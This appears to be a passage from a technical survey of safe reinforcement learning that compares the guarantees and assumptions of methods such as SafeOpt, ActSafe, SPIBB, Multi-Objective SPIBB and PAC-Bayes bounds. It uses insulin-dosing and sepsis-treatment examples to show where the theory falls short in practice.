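Suppose a policy has one parameter $x$, with a known cost of 0.2 at $x = 0$, a limit of 1 and an assumed slope of at most 2. Every value within 0.4 of zero is then safe, because $0.2 + 2 \times 0.4 = 1$. If the agent tries $x = 0.4$ and the upper bound on the cost there is 0.6, it can safely move another 0.2, to $x = 0.6$. If the bound at 0.6 is 0.9, the next step is only 0.05, because the steps get shorter as the bound approaches the limit.

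In each round, SafeOpt considers settings that might be the best and settings where a good result would enlarge the safe set. It picks the one whose value is most uncertain. An agent that only pursued reward might never test the edge of its safe set, and the best policy may lie beyond that edge.

SafeOpt expands its set of known-safe settings in small steps, so it can't cross a dangerous region. If it starts below 0.7, costs are over the limit between 0.7 and 0.9, and the best setting is at 1.2, SafeOpt will not find it. Its guarantee of finding a good setting covers only those it can reach safely. It also searches over a grid, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. With 100 values per parameter, two parameters give 10,000 combinations and eight give $10^{16}$.

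### Counting visits to states

In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues took a step from tuning a few numbers towards learning a whole policy, with an algorithm that learns a model of how the state changes. They defined safety as stability, using a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must keep falling so that the system settles down. According to As and colleagues, the method assumes a simulator that can be queried at will, so it doesn't suit an agent that can learn only by acting.

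When there are finitely many states and actions, an algorithm can build its confidence set by counting how often it has tried each action in each state. Efroni and colleagues analyzed several such algorithms in 2020. These algorithms are optimistic, meaning that they assume untried actions are good until the data show otherwise. Their total excess cost over $K$ episodes can grow in proportion to $\sqrt K$. The average excess per episode shrinks toward zero, but the bound on the total is ten times as high with 100 times as many episodes.

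Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, showed that an agent with a known safe policy can avoid violations altogether. Their algorithm stays optimistic about reward but is pessimistic about cost. For an action tried $N$ times in a given state at a given step, it uses the cost estimate

$$\hat c + (1+T|\mathcal S|)\sqrt{Z/N},$$

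where $\hat c$ is the average observed cost, $T$ is the number of steps in an episode, $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states and $Z$ is a logarithmic factor that depends on $\delta$. The agent repeats the known safe policy until that policy's own pessimistic cost is less than halfway from its true cost to the limit. From then on, it runs whichever policy has the highest optimistic reward among those with a pessimistic cost within the limit.

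With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy used in the $K$ episodes is feasible, and the total reward lost compared with the best feasible policy grows as $\sqrt K$ (up to logarithmic factors). The bound on this loss is inversely proportional to the gap between the safe starting policy's cost and the limit, so learning is slow when that policy is barely within the limit.

The constants in the formula make the algorithm slow even on a tiny problem. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps per episode, the agent must stay on the safe policy for more than 500 million episodes before it may try anything else. This assumes a cost limit of 1, a safe policy with a cost of 0.5, $\delta = 0.05$ and a planned total of one billion episodes. The theorem shows that learning without violations is possible, but the algorithm as written is too slow to use on patients.

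Liu and colleagues' second algorithm is for an agent that knows the cost of some safe policy but not the policy itself. It uses a Lagrange multiplier and trains toward a stricter limit, which it gradually relaxes. The total excess cost then stays below a constant, however long training lasts. This guarantee is weaker than near-zero violation because episodes below the limit cancel episodes above it in the total, so a policy that is 5 over the limit followed by one that is 5 under counts as no violation.

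DOPE (Bura et al., 2022) is also a zero-violation algorithm. These algorithms need more data as the number of states and actions grows, so they don't extend to camera images or to continuous quantities such as blood sugar.

### Plausible environments in continuous problems

ActSafe (As et al.) handles continuous states by fitting a Gaussian process to how the state changes. It runs a policy only if the policy's expected cost is within the limit in the worst plausible environment. At first it ignores reward and picks the safe policies that visit the states and actions where the model is most uncertain. Once the set of safe policies is large enough, it switches to maximizing reward.

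As and colleagues prove that every policy is feasible with probability at least $1-\delta$, and that the final policy is close to the best one reachable. The number of episodes that the second result requires grows with at least the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64.

ActSafe explored for ten episodes on each of two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, without incurring any safety cost. A version that relied on the average model did incur cost. For tasks with camera images, ActSafe used neural networks instead of the Gaussian process, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. It kept policy updates within the limit with a log barrier, a penalty (also used in training language models) that rises without bound as cost nears the limit. ActSafe then violated the limit far less than other methods,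 but only after a warm-up of 200,000 steps when the limit didn't apply. Such a warm-up is reasonable for a robot in a padded laboratory, but not for a patient, who would need protection most during that period.

Finding the worst plausible environment is hard because there are infinitely many. Vignola and colleagues instead draw a finite number $M$ of environments from the Gaussian process and require the policy to stay within a slightly stricter limit, $d - \Delta$, in all of them. This guarantees that every policy is feasible with probability at least $1-2\delta$, and the proof is short.

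With enough samples, at least one sampled environment $f^m$ differs from the true one by at most a small amount $\zeta$ in every coordinate of the next state. Swapping one for the other changes any policy's expected cost by at most

$$\Delta = \zeta\sqrt{n}\;\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma},$$

where $n$ is the number of coordinates, $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a step and $\sigma$ is the size of the random noise. Nobody knows which sample is the close one, but the policy passed in all of them, so it passed in that one too. Its true cost is therefore at most $(d-\Delta)+\Delta = d$.

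The theorem can require a very large number of samples. It assumes a known bound $B$ on how large the difference between the true environment and the initial model can be and how sharply it can vary. For a state with seven coordinates, $B = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires at least 3.6 million sampled environments, and more if $\zeta$ is small. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their Gaussian process experiments. Their main runs also drew fresh randomness at every step, which the proof does not cover, although a version closer to the theory had no violations either.

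They also tested the method on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a barrier of tires. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a limit of 15 per episode, so light contact was allowed. A safe but slow policy first collected 25,000 observations, about seven minutes of driving at 60 per second. The car then learned for 75 episodes, and they repeated the experiment three times. The method used five neural networks in place of the sampled environments. The car improved on the first policy and stayed within the limit. A version that applied the limit only to the networks' average prediction had higher costs.

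This shows that the approach can work on fast, real hardware. It says little about the failure probability, since $\delta$ applies to a whole training run and there were only three. No failures in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%. In simulation, they report no violations in 25 runs per task, which would still allow a rate of 11% even if the runs were fully independent. (They were not, because groups of five shared the same initial training.)

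### Practicing on simulated tasks first

Another way to reduce the risk is to do most of the learning before the agent starts the real task. In meta-learning, an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) apply this to safe exploration in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*. Their agent can violate limits freely in simulation, but every policy it runs on the real task must satisfy them.

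During training, the algorithm collects a set of simulated tasks varied enough that almost any new task will resemble one of them. It learns a nearly optimal policy for each, and one policy that is safe on all of them. On the real task, it starts from the safe policy and gradually mixes in the others, picking one policy at random at the start of each run.

In the insulin example, suppose 4% of days are bad under the safe policy and the limit is 10%. A new policy about which nothing is known could make every day bad, but mixing it with the safe policy, so that it is used on only 6% of days, keeps the expected rate at 9.8% or less. As evidence grows that the new policy is safer than that, its share can rise.

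Ni and Kamgarpour prove that with high probability the agent explores safely and ends up close to optimal. The number of real trials it needs depends on how varied the tasks are, and no longer on the number of states and actions. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. In a small grid world, their method stayed safe and learned faster than both existing methods that start from scratch and an earlier meta-learning method.

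The main assumption is that one policy is safe, with some margin, on every possible task. This is plausible for a robot that can move slowly. A very low insulin dose prevents low blood sugar in every patient, but if high blood sugar is also limited, there may be no single dose that keeps them all within both limits.

### Shields, safety critics and recovery policies

The methods so far choose whole policies. A simpler approach is to let the agent learn with any ordinary algorithm and check each action just before the agent takes it. A shield removes unsafe actions from the available options, and a safety filter replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. The safety proof depends on how these checks identify unsafe actions. If they use a correct model of the environment or a valid bound on cost, the agent is safe whatever it has learned.

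MASE, the emergency-stop algorithm from Wachi and colleagues, is a shield of this kind. Ordinary shields only block actions, but MASE also penalizes actions that lead to an emergency stop. The penalty is small while the cost estimates are uncertain and grows as they improve. MASE also recalculates old penalties as it learns. It violated no constraints during training in a grid world and in Safety Gym.

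Keeping an agent safe during training doesn't ensure that it learns. As and colleagues warn that a safety filter can make exploration arbitrarily bad. If the filter overrides every attempt to leave the region the agent already knows, the agent never gets the data that would show other regions are safe.

A safety critic is a neural network trained to predict whether an action will lead to harm later. The agent avoids actions that the critic rates as too risky. This method requires no hand-built model and has worked well on real robots, but the critic's predictions are only estimates. They are least reliable early in training, before the critic has seen many examples of harm. Most safety critics have no proven limit on this risk, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2020) trained a deliberately pessimistic critic and derived an upper bound on the probability that a policy update breaks the limit.

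A recovery policy is a second policy that brings the system back to safety. Thananjeyan and colleagues (2021) combined one with a safety critic, so that the recovery policy takes over when the predicted risk is too high. If both parts are learned, there is generally no guarantee that the switch will come in time or that the recovery will succeed. A backup controller with known properties can support a proof of safety. GoSafe, a 2021 extension of SafeOpt, uses one to try settings outside the known safe set and return before harm occurs, which lets it reach safe regions that SafeOpt cannot.

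Where there is no proof, researchers have to measure how much harm occurs during training, usually as the average cost per step. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) shows two paths with similar total costs, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three. It proposes also tracking the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps.

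### The starting policy

Every proof of safety from the first episode requires a safe starting point. SafeOpt needs at least one safe setting. Vignola and colleagues need the stronger condition of a policy that is within the limit by some margin in every environment that is plausible before learning begins. The less the designers know, the more environments are plausible and the harder such a policy is to find.

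Current practice is the obvious starting policy, but these algorithms can't begin if it exceeds the limit. If a patient's present settings seem safe, a held-out safety test on the patient's own records can confirm it. The test's failure probability is then added to that of training, so if each is 5%, the chance that at least one policy exceeds the limit is at most 10%.

### When the assumed slope is wrong

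The assumed slope is harder to check. In the earlier example, the algorithm used a cost of 0.2 and an assumed slope of 2 to certify every setting up to a distance of 0.4. If the true slope is 4, the cost at that distance can be $0.2 + 4 \times 0.4 = 1.8$, almost twice the limit. The algorithm would try that setting in its first step, and its guarantee would still appear to hold.

The Gaussian process brings in another such assumption. For the upper bound to hold with probability $1-\delta$, the factor $\beta_t$ has to be at least

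$$\beta_t = B + (\text{a term for measurement noise}),$$

where $B$ is an upper bound on the cost function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that goes with the chosen Gaussian process. Roughly speaking, the norm is larger for functions that vary more sharply. ActSafe and the algorithm of Vignola and colleagues use the same kind of bound for the environment.

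Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of describing this norm and found none that turns an engineer's knowledge into a number. As far as they could tell, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had sidestepped the problem by replacing $\beta_t$ with a rule of thumb, often a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. That invalidates the proof. To see whether it matters in practice, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function with each of three choices:

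| How $\beta_t$ was set | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 2,862 |
| Correct formula, norm set too low at 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Correct formula, true norm | 0 |

In the last two rows $\delta$ was 0.01, which allows about 100 unsafe runs. The theorem's guarantee held when its assumption was met, but a wrong norm led to more than 13 times the permitted number of unsafe runs. The exact counts come from one function and don't carry over to other problems, but one counterexample is enough to show that the rule of thumb isn't safe.

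Choosing a very large $B$ as a precaution often prevents learning, because the upper bounds become so high that no new setting qualifies as safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that algorithms like SafeOpt can't currently be made safe in practice as long as their safety relies on a bound on the norm.

Fiedler and colleagues' own solution, called LoSBO, keeps the slope but takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. If a trial at $x$ gives a measured cost $y$, and the measurement error is never more than $E$, a new setting $x'$ counts as safe when

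$$y + E + L\,\|x-x'\| \le d.$$

The true cost at $x$ is at most $y + E$, and it can rise by at most $L\|x-x'\|$ between $x$ and $x'$. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, the guarantee therefore holds with certainty, not just with high probability. The Gaussian process is still used to choose what to try next, but its errors can only slow learning. Fiedler and colleagues do not prove that LoSBO explores well, although it did in their experiments.

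LoSBO suits a motor with a sensor of known accuracy better than insulin dosing. If the cost is 1 for a bad day and 0 for any other, one day's result can differ from the true rate by almost 1. With $E$ that large and a limit of 0.10, no new setting could qualify as safe. Averaging over many days reduces the error, but the error bound then holds only with high probability.

Fiedler and colleagues argued that a Lipschitz constant, which bounds a function's slope, at least has a clear meaning, so an engineer may know it in advance. They agreed that it shouldn't be estimated during learning, because the trials needed to estimate it must themselves be safe. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) reply in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm.

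Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate the norm as learning proceeds. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data so far and takes a value near the top of their norms as $B$. With more data, the functions become more alike and the estimate gets tighter. On an artificial function with a true norm of 5, their algorithm found the best setting safely. SafeOpt was too cautious to find it with $B = 25$ and tried unsafe settings with $B = 1$. On a real pendulum, the new algorithm improved a controller over 30 trials, none of them unsafe. It could also tune up to eight parameters at once by searching small regions around settings already tried.

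All trials are provably safe with probability at least $(1-\gamma)(1-\delta)$, where $\gamma$ is the chance that the norm estimate is too low. In the experiments, this guarantee itself holds with 99% confidence, because it depends on the random functions drawn. With the chosen values of $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the guaranteed probability is 89%, which is weak for a system where one failure is serious. The norm estimate was too low for only two of the 200 artificial functions checked.

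The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this is a prior belief about the true function. The check on 200 functions can't show whether the belief is reasonable, because those functions were also random combinations of the same building blocks. Their method therefore replaces a guess about one number with a guess about a distribution, which is an improvement when real cost functions resemble the random ones.

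Data from safe trials may not reveal how steeply the cost rises outside the safe region. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a constant $a$ at every step. The state slowly shrinks toward zero when $a = 0.9999$ and grows without limit when $a = 1.0001$. After 100,000 steps, it is less than a ten-thousandth of its original size in the first case and about 22,000 times its original size in the second. An agent that has tried only values up to 0.999 has seen only gradual changes. An engineer who knows the equation can work out that the danger starts at $a = 1$ without running any trials, but there is no equation that exact for a patient's response to insulin.

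## Improving a policy from logged data without a separate test

A held-out safety test uses up scarce records, and it accepts or rejects the whole policy, so one bad change can cause several good ones to be rejected. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, call this all-or-nothing choice a major limitation. They argue for deciding state by state whether to change the policy. If a patient's records cover hundreds of ordinary mornings but only three after heavy exercise, an algorithm could improve the dosing on ordinary mornings and leave it unchanged after exercise.

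Researchers call this problem safe policy improvement. The usual guarantee compares the new policy with the baseline $\pi_b$:

$$\Pr_D\big(J_r(a(D)) \ge J_r(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\zeta$ is a loss of reward that the user is willing to tolerate. To learn from all the data and still have a guarantee, the algorithm needs an error bound that holds for every policy it might choose, not just for one candidate.

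### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

The best-known method is SPIBB, introduced in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019). It counts how often each state-action pair appears in the logged data. If a pair appears fewer than $N$ times, the new policy copies the baseline policy's probability for it. In each state, the algorithm gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that appear at least $N$ times.

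Those values come from a model of the environment built from the same counts. If 30 of 40 large doses after a high reading led to a normal reading, the model uses a probability of 0.75 for that outcome. Changing the policy in one state alters the value of actions that lead to that state, so the algorithm recomputes the values and updates the policy again until it stops changing.

Here is an invented example with $N = 10$:

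| Reading | Dose | Times seen | Estimated value | Baseline probability | SPIBB probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | small | 31 | 7 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Normal | standard | 65 | 6 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Normal | large | 4 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| High | small | 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| High | standard | 11 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| High | large | 3 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

An ordinary offline algorithm would always give the large dose, based on seven recorded injections. After a normal reading, SPIBB switches from the standard dose to the small one because it has enough data on both. After a high reading, only the standard dose has enough data, so SPIBB cannot shift probability to another dose and keeps the baseline policy.

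Laroche and colleagues also tried a looser variant that can lower the probability of a rarely seen action but not raise it. In the table, it would move the 10% probability of a small dose after a high reading to the standard dose. The variant has no safety proof, but it did better than the original in most of their experiments.

### The data the theorem requires

Let $\hat J_r$ be the reward that the estimated model predicts, and $V_{\max}$ the largest absolute value that the total reward can have. The theorem for SPIBB says that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

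$$J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_b) \;\ge\; \hat J_r(\pi) - \hat J_r(\pi_b) - \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,2^{|\mathcal S|}}{\delta}},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The true improvement is at least the predicted improvement minus an error margin.

The proof first bounds the error in the estimated probabilities for all the well-recorded pairs at once. This error can shift the predicted reward of any allowed policy by at most half the margin. The baseline is also an allowed policy, so the predicted difference in reward between it and any other allowed policy can be off by at most the full margin. Since the bound covers every allowed policy, it still holds after the algorithm has used the same data to pick one. This coverage makes the logarithmic term larger, because the quantity inside the logarithm grows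 with the number of pairs and with the $2^{|\mathcal S|}$ possible sets of next states.

The model may be badly wrong about rarely seen state-action pairs, so the proof treats "take a well-recorded action, then follow the baseline until the next choice among well-recorded actions" as a single merged action. Because the baseline produced the data, the steps recorded after each visit to the first pair follow the baseline, and $N$ visits give $N$ samples of the merged action. The theorem therefore requires data from the baseline. The algorithm also requires the baseline's probabilities, although *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one can estimate them from the dataset.

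Laroche and colleagues' main test problem has 25 states, 4 actions, a discount of 0.95 and a total reward between 0 and 1. For a margin of 0.1 at $\delta = 0.1$, the formula requires an $N$ of about 32 million visits to every state-action pair that the policy changes. The experiments used values of $N$ between 5 and 100, mostly 20 or below. At $N = 20$ the margin is 126, but no two policies in this problem can differ by more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the policies in those experiments.

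Later work has reduced the required $N$, but it is still far too large. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) rewrites each action as a chain of steps with two possible outcomes each, so $N$ grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of the number itself. This makes $N$ more than 30 times smaller with 1,000 states and 4 actions, but on the small test problem $N$ only falls to about 17 million, or about 12 million with the tightest version of the paper's bound.

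*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) uses knowledge about the environment to learn from less data. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping is unknown but the same in many places, so the algorithm can pool the counts from all of them. The paper reports needing several orders of magnitude less data, but also notes that people still set $N$ by hand because the theoretical values are impractical. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) checks the bounds of the provably safe algorithms and concludes that the bounds become useful only with "huge amounts of data".

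### The comparison with High Confidence Policy Improvement

Laroche and colleagues compared SPIBB with other offline methods, including High Confidence Policy Improvement, the test-based algorithm of Thomas and colleagues. An agent had to cross a 5 × 5 grid from corner to corner, moving in the intended direction 75% of the time and slipping sideways or backward otherwise. The baseline policy earned a reward of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. They generated datasets of 10 to 10,000 episodes, used every method to train a policy on each one, and calculated each policy's true reward. They did this 100,000 times and reported the average reward over all runs and over the worst 1%, which shows how badly a method can do with an unlucky dataset.

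Ordinary offline learning beat the baseline on average. But it fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from very large datasets, because it exploited actions recorded only once or twice. High Confidence Policy Improvement was nearly safe in the worst 1% of runs but performed well below the best policy. SPIBB with $N = 20$ was safe and came close to the best policy on large datasets.

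The experiments also included randomly generated problems. When the baseline was already close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. When the baseline was poor, ordinary learning was safe too, and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets.

However, Laroche and colleagues ran the test-based method in an unusual way. They tried values of $\delta$ from 0.1 to 1 for the Student's $t$ bound and chose 0.9, a confidence level of 10%, as the best compromise between average and worst-case results. At this $\delta$, the "lower bound" is above the estimate, by about 1.28 standard errors for a large sample. It therefore favors candidates with noisy estimates, whereas a safety test should penalize them. They also scored 11 mixtures of the learned policy and the baseline on the same held-out data and returned the best, so the guarantee of a single test wouldn't apply at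 any $\delta$.

Neither method, then, had a meaningful guarantee in this comparison. The results are good evidence that copying the baseline where data are scarce works well, and that it produces more improvement from a small dataset than choosing among mixtures by importance sampling. They don't show that SPIBB is safer than a held-out test at $\delta = 0.05$, which would keep the baseline more often and so improve less but also do harm less often. Laroche and colleagues could also tune the competing methods using true rewards from the simulator, but a clinic would have to choose $N$ without them.

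Choosing such a setting without testing it can be risky. Another method in the benchmark subtracts $\kappa/\sqrt{n}$ from the reward of any state-action pair seen $n$ times. The theoretical value of $\kappa$ was 100, but on the grid the method behaved like ordinary learning at 0.002, worked well at 0.003 and was too conservative to approach the goal at 0.004.

### Comparing both policies in the same environment

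SPIBB fixes where to trust the data before it optimizes. Petrik and colleagues had earlier tried to find the best balance directly. They take the set $\Xi$ of all environments that are plausible given the data, and look for the policy with the largest improvement in the worst of them:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\big(J_r(\pi,\xi) - J_r(\pi_b,\xi)\big).$$

"Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret" presents a method that chooses the policy with the largest worst-case improvement in return over the baseline, across a set $\Xi$ of possible environments. Copying the baseline always gives a difference of zero, so the chosen policy can't be worse than the baseline if the true environment is in $\Xi$.

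The more common check compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case, so it can reject a policy that is certain to be better. In one of Petrik and colleagues' examples, the baseline earns either −10 or +10, depending on an unknown fact about the environment, and a new policy earns 1 more in either case. The common check compares −9 with +10 and rejects the new policy. Minimizing regret accepts it, because regret compares the two policies in the same environment. A held-out test can get the same benefit by bounding the difference between the two policies instead of bounding each one separately.

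Sometimes only a randomized policy can guarantee an improvement over the baseline. Suppose one action beats the baseline by 1 in the first of two plausible environments and ties with it in the second, while another action does the reverse. Either action alone might bring no improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin improves on the baseline by ½ on average in both environments.

Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Their approximation makes the problem tractable by treating the effects of the baseline's own actions as known exactly. In a simulation of electricity trading with a battery, the approximation gave the best results in most cases, averaged over five runs. The battery's physics was known, so only the price movements among 10 levels were uncertain, rather than the outcomes of all 1,000 state-action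 pairs.

The approximation makes sense when the baseline always takes the same action in a given state and has produced plenty of data. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline takes each action at least some of the time, the approximation assumes there is no uncertainty and becomes ordinary offline learning. The extra safety check that would restore the guarantee always failed in their experiments.

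### Several objectives and a cost limit

The methods above protect only a single reward, so a new policy could earn more while causing more harm. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) requires the new policy to do at least as well as the baseline on every objective, up to a small tolerance, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The user weights the objectives to choose what to improve, and the guarantee limits how much a badly chosen weight can worsen any of them.

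Their algorithm replaces the sharp cutoff at $N$ visits with a budget for change in each state:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s) - \pi_b(a\mid s)\big| \le \kappa,$$

where $e(s,a)$ is the possible error in the model for that pair. Moving probability toward a poorly recorded action uses up the budget faster. If $e$ is 0.1 for the standard dose and 0.5 for the large one, moving 10% of the probability from one to the other uses 0.06.

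This budget comes from *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), whose safety proof wrongly assumed that uncertainty doesn't grow much from one step to the next. Scholl and colleagues gave a counterexample in which an action leads to several states with equal probability, so each of those states has less data than the action itself. At a discount of 0.95, two possible next states are enough to break the assumption. Their repaired algorithm also requires the new policy to have an advantage over the baseline in the estimated model. Satija and colleagues impose a similar condition in every state and for every objective.

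They prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, no objective falls by more than $\kappa V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Like SPIBB's guarantee, this bound is weak at practical settings. With their discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a budget of $\kappa = 0.01$ allows a loss of $V_{\max}$, and a budget of $\kappa = 0.1$ allows a loss of $10V_{\max}$, which is larger than the difference in value between any two policies.

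The same approach can enforce a fixed cost limit $d$. The upper bound on the new policy's cost is the sum of the baseline's cost, the predicted change from the model, and the error margin. If this bound is above $d$, the algorithm returns No Solution Found. This gives a Seldonian guarantee using a bound on the model's error instead of a held-out test.

Satija and colleagues tested Multi-Objective SPIBB on 100 random 10 × 10 grids, where an agent had to reach a goal quickly while avoiding pits. The datasets had 10 to 2,000 episodes, and $\delta$ was 0.1. A run counted as a failure if the new policy was slower than the baseline or stepped into more pits. Optimizing the weighted sum alone often failed at every dataset size. Multi-Objective SPIBB with a small budget and a version of High Confidence Policy Improvement both kept failures below 10%. With tuned settings, Multi-Objective SPIBB improved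 the policy more than High Confidence Policy Improvement did from the same data.

This comparison is fairer than the 2019 one because the test-based method ran at a sensible confidence level. The test-based method was still at a slight disadvantage because Satija and colleagues divided $\delta$ between the two objectives, which is unnecessary when one candidate has to pass both tests.

They then applied the methods to the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) into 25 actions. One objective was survival, worth 100 for a patient who lived and −100 for one who died. The other was a cost of 10 for each treatment that appeared fewer than 10 times in the training data. These are the estimates when the user asked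 only for better survival:

| Policy | Survival score | Rare-treatment cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary learning | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Multi-Objective SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| High Confidence Policy Improvement | 66.0 | 13.4 |

The 97.7 is probably too high. Nobody treated patients with these policies, and the estimates are least reliable for policies that differ greatly from what the clinicians did. The clinicians' most common choice was to give no vasopressors in 722 of the 750 states. Ordinary learning recommended vasopressors in 562 of those 722 states, while Multi-Objective SPIBB recommended them in 93 when the user gave both objectives equal weight. Satija and colleagues warn that none of the policies is ready for hospital use. The experiment shows that Multi-Objective SPIBB prevents drastic changes based on a few cases, but it can't show that more patients would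 survive.

### Certifying a policy on the data that trained it

SPIBB can reuse its data because its error bound covers all the allowed policies at once. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") do the same without a model of the environment. Before seeing the data, the designer chooses a probability distribution $P$ over policies, called the prior. Training produces a new distribution $Q$, and the agent draws a policy from $Q$ for each episode. If every episode's cost is between 0 and 1 and there are $n$ independent episodes, a standard version says that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $Q$ at once,

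$$J_c(Q) \le \hat J_c(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $J_c(Q)$ is the expected cost averaged over the policies in $Q$, and $\hat J_c(Q)$ is the same average on the training data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how far training has moved $Q$ from the prior $P$. The algorithm can search without restriction, but the bound gets looser as $Q$ moves further from $P$.

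Suppose a clinic assigns equal probability to 150 insulin settings before training, and training selects one of them. The divergence is $\ln 150$, about 5. If the clinic could score all 150 settings on the same 400 days, and the chosen one had 6% bad days, the PAC-Bayes bound at $\delta = 0.05$ would be 18.1%, compared with 12.1% for Hoeffding's bound on 400 held-out days. A held-out test would have used another 100 days to choose the candidate. Including those days in the PAC-Bayes calculation only lowers the bound to 16.9%.

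For a short list, it is better to divide $\delta$ by the number of candidates, as Thomas and colleagues did with their 28 bounds in the insulin experiment. With 150 settings and 400 days, that gives 16.0%. PAC-Bayes is more useful when the number of policies is infinite, as with a neural network whose weights the agent draws at random.

The certificate applies to the average over $Q$, so some policies in $Q$ may exceed the limit. The prior also can't depend on the data used to compute the bound. A trained neural network usually ends up far from any prior chosen in advance, so designers often fit the prior on part of the data and compute the bound on the rest, which means splitting the data again. If the records come from another policy, importance weights can push the costs far above 1, so the simple formula no longer applies.

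### What each guarantee assumes

A held-out test needs independent episodes that were not used to choose the candidate. If the baseline produced those episodes, the test also needs the baseline's action probabilities. The number of states doesn't matter, nor does whether anyone has described them correctly.

SPIBB's theorem requires a finite set of states, and the next state must depend only on the current state and action. Insulin dosing violates the second condition if the state is only a blood glucose reading, because a reading of 180 calls for a different dose after a run than after a slice of cake. Even with ten thousand such readings, an algorithm could still have the wrong model, and the bound would not reveal the error. A held-out test would count the resulting bad days, as long as the test data include both kinds of day. The sepsis study has the same weakness, since its guarantee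 assumes that the 750 groups capture everything relevant about a patient.

The theorem also does not extend to continuous states, where the same state almost never occurs twice. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues replaced the counts with a measure of how many similar situations the data contained, and used a neural network to estimate the values. Over 300 runs, ordinary learning did worse than the baseline on average, while SPIBB beat the baseline even in the worst 10% of runs once $N$ was at least 8. This result is useful but comes without a guarantee. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) say in *Deep SPI* that existing guarantees for safe policy improvement still mostly cover offline problems with a finite table of states. Their own theory extends to neural networks, but for an agent that keeps collecting new data.

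Long episodes favor the model-based methods over importance sampling, which performs poorly on them. Laroche and colleagues point out that if $V_{\max}$ stays fixed, SPIBB's error margin grows only in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that matter.

A designer can also combine the two approaches by training a policy with a cautious method and then testing it. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) does this for choices between two options. The learned policy can abstain in uncertain cases, where the baseline is used instead. The algorithm then uses held-out data to compute a lower bound on the improvement over the baseline. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the error rate never exceeded the permitted 5%. With a test like this, SPIBB could use a practical $N$ like 20 to propose policies without weakening the guarantee.

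## How much data a held-out test needs and how often it can be repeated

Critics of held-out tests object that splitting wastes data and that the algorithm still often returns NSF. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing tests are so strict, and are applied to so few candidates, that users return to the baseline too often. Some of these problems would remain without the split, because any test needs a certain amount of evidence.

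### From margin to sample size

Under Hoeffding's inequality, a policy passes when its observed cost is far enough below the limit. If $m$ is that margin and $b$ is the range of the cost, solving the formula for the number of episodes gives

$$n \ge \frac{b^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2m^2}.$$

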